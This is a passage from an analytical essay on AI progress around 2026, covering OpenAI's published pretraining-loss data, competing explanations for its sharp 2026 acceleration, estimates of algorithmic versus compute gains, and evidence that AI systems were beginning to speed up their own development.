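These influences are difficult to measure separately. Epoch AI noted that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute for each answer within the same few months, and that abilities began improving faster at about that time. All of these methods use compute, so the gains fit a broad version of the scaling hypothesis, but not the narrower version in which models improve through lower pretraining loss.

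### OpenAI's loss data and the break in early 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, still largely believes the narrower version. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued on 22 November that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. This is close to Gwern's 2020 argument. Pachocki supported it with a record OpenAI had kept secret, the loss (which he called log-perplexity) of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code.

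GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. That forecast has little basis, since, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

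In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) focused on how fast the loss fell. They plotted the data for 13 models against release date and fitted two straight lines. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, although its loss of 0.732 was the lowest.

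Steady growth in compute can't produce such a break, so either something unusual happened in 2026 or something had gone wrong earlier. Under the 2020 formula, multiplying effective compute by the same factor every year lowers the loss by the same percentage every year. If effective compute had been doubling annually, it would have had to grow about 128-fold a year for the loss to fall seven times as fast.

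gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, favours the second possibility. By this account, OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up its pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the methods it had accumulated and also use the larger computers it had bought in the meantime. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but thinks it is the explanation that others have to beat.

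In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models.

The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the newer tokens tend to be longer. A longer token contains more to predict, so its loss is higher even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, some progress in 2024 is missing from the graph, and the early line looks too flat. Ord suspects that the graph's whole shape is an artefact. OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen code to test on. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape, and a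 change of tokens in 2024 would not by itself make the loss fall so fast in 2026.

The decline in Anthropic's losses sped up much less. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 they fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview to 0.225 for Anthropic's best unreleased model, or about 0.043 a year. That is a bit more than twice the early rate, compared with seven times at OpenAI. If a new discovery or help from AI had transformed pretraining everywhere, Anthropic should have seen a jump closer to OpenAI's. The difference makes gw's explanation more likely, at least for much of the break.

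Capability indices accelerated much less than the fall in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR researchers suggested this was because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which the loss does not measure. METR presented the idea as a hypothesis, in a note that had received less review than its usual reports. If it is right, models became more capable in 2024 and 2025 by making better use of long answers while pretraining stood still. The fall in loss in 2026 would then have changed the source of progress more than its speed.

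### Estimates of how much algorithms contribute

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls each year. Ho and colleagues used their ability scale to estimate this factor and got about six. A laboratory that trained a model with 10^25 operations this year, and another with the same amount two years later, would then have

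6 × 6 = 36

times the effective compute without having bought any more hardware. If it also raised its physical compute by 2.6 times a year, effective compute would grow more than 240-fold.

The answer depends heavily on the yearly gain from algorithms. Alexander used a threefold gain to correct Cotra's forecast, which compounds to nine times in two years, whereas a sixfold gain compounds to 36. Over the six years since GPT-3, a sixfold yearly gain would multiply effective compute by about 47,000, compared with a factor of at most about 320 from the physical compute of most 2026 Claude models. Algorithms would then account for about two-thirds of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude. A threefold yearly gain would multiply effective compute by about 730, and the algorithms' share would be just over half. Kaplan's claim that algorithms have dominated therefore holds easily with the higher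 estimate but only barely with the lower one.

The sixfold figure has its own weaknesses. It depends on describing a model's ability with one number, but Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that used images. Many of the scores came from outside sources that tested models in different ways. An estimate based on training compute also counts longer reasoning as a gain in efficiency, even though the user pays for the extra reasoning when running the model.

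Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effects of data and training recipes separately in a controlled experiment at a much smaller scale. They took one public recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss, because losses on different collections of text aren't comparable. With a budget of 10^19 operations, six years of better data gave the same improvement as 12 times the compute, and six years of better recipes gave the same improvement as 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so a new recipe did not need new data to work.

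Multiplied together, these gains come to about 44-fold, or a factor of 1.9 a year. There are several possible reasons why this is far below six. Patel and Han studied only pretraining, which excludes reinforcement learning, and had no access to methods that companies keep secret. Their largest budget was also a ten-millionth of 10^26, and some methods help only in large runs. Davidson's essay on scale-dependent algorithms illustrates this with made-up numbers. "Mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might save 10 per cent of the compute at 10^20 operations but make training four times as efficient at 10^25.

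Patel and Han caution that their result does not mean work on models mattered little. They think this work mainly made it possible to use large amounts of compute, because training at greater scale fails in new ways, such as unstable gradients and memory shortages. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text. If so, their ratio of 12 to 3.7 would shrink or even reverse at the frontier. They did not test synthetic data, and if it proves a poor substitute for new text written by people, the gains from data, which were the larger share in their experiment, could run out.

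### Whether cleverness matters after all

Amodei argued in his memo that new techniques don't matter very much, and he told Patel in February 2026 that he had seen little to contradict this. Ten months later, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated. One reading is that the memo was wrong. By the sixfold estimate, a laboratory using the methods of 2026 with GPT-3's compute budget would have nearly 150 times the effective compute of one using the methods of 2020 with 10^26 operations.

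That calculation assumes that the new methods work as well with little compute as with a lot, which is doubtful for the reasons given by Davidson and by Patel and Han. This doubt leads to the other reading, in which the gains come from general methods that researchers find by running large experiments. The improvements in Patel and Han's study are better filters for web pages, steadier training and more efficient use of chips, rather than theories of grammar or reasoning. Several belong under items on Amodei's own list, such as data quality and numerical conditioning, and reinforcement learning belongs under the choice of objective. Kaplan's remark that research still needs a great deal of compute also supports this reading and matches what Sutskever told Musk in 2017 about large experiments.

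The second reading seems closer to what happened, but it defends the memo only by changing what the memo says. The memo lists good data and a good objective without specifying how much improving them could help, and improving them turned out to help more than adding chips to a single training run. Those improvements took cleverness, though not the kind Sutton warned against. The memo was right that these methods would be general, but it didn't suggest that they might contribute more than compute, and "The Big Blob of Compute" was a misleading name for a hypothesis in which they do.

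Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute the experiments took. If Anthropic used ten times as much compute on research as on its final training runs, the low figures for those runs would be weak evidence of how important compute has been. Kaplan did not publish the figure for research, which would help settle the question more than any of the others.

### AI as a source of new methods

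In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, a cause that was not in the memo. This is an early form of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates a growing share of its development work to AI, and adds that a system able to design its own successor without help does not exist yet and is not inevitable.

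The public evidence for this is mostly about programming. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Amodei had called the share of code written by AI a weak measure of productivity, and the amount of code is not much better. METR saw more evidence than the public did and attributed most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI. But it also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

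The blogger nostalgebraist proposes one such interpretation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so perhaps Anthropic was just getting the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. This also fits the table above, in which o1 was ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's date of summer 2026, unless he was describing a second acceleration that the public data are too sparse to show.

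If AI did cause most of it, laboratories can now also use chips to produce algorithms, by running more copies of a model as researchers. Whether this process becomes self-reinforcing depends on how much the extra researchers can do without more chips for their experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: more capable AI does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. He thinks a doubling of speed from AI's work rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop the process almost at once, though it does not rule out a shortage later. The value of many of the best methods may also be apparent only in larger training runs, but he thinks this effect is probably small.

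Patel and Han mention a reason to expect AI to be good at this work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had told Patel that many past improvements in training data look like things an automated researcher could find by training a model on each version of the data and keeping the version that worked best. Such experiments have clear results, which suits the models' strengths, but they also use a lot of compute.

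The two explanations of Anthropic's acceleration imply different rates of improvement in 2027. If reinforcement learning arrived late and gave a one-time boost, the company's models should keep improving at about their present rate, then more slowly once that stage uses as much compute as pretraining. If AI is now the main source of new methods, the rate should keep rising as the models get better at research, even if training runs stay below 10^26 operations.
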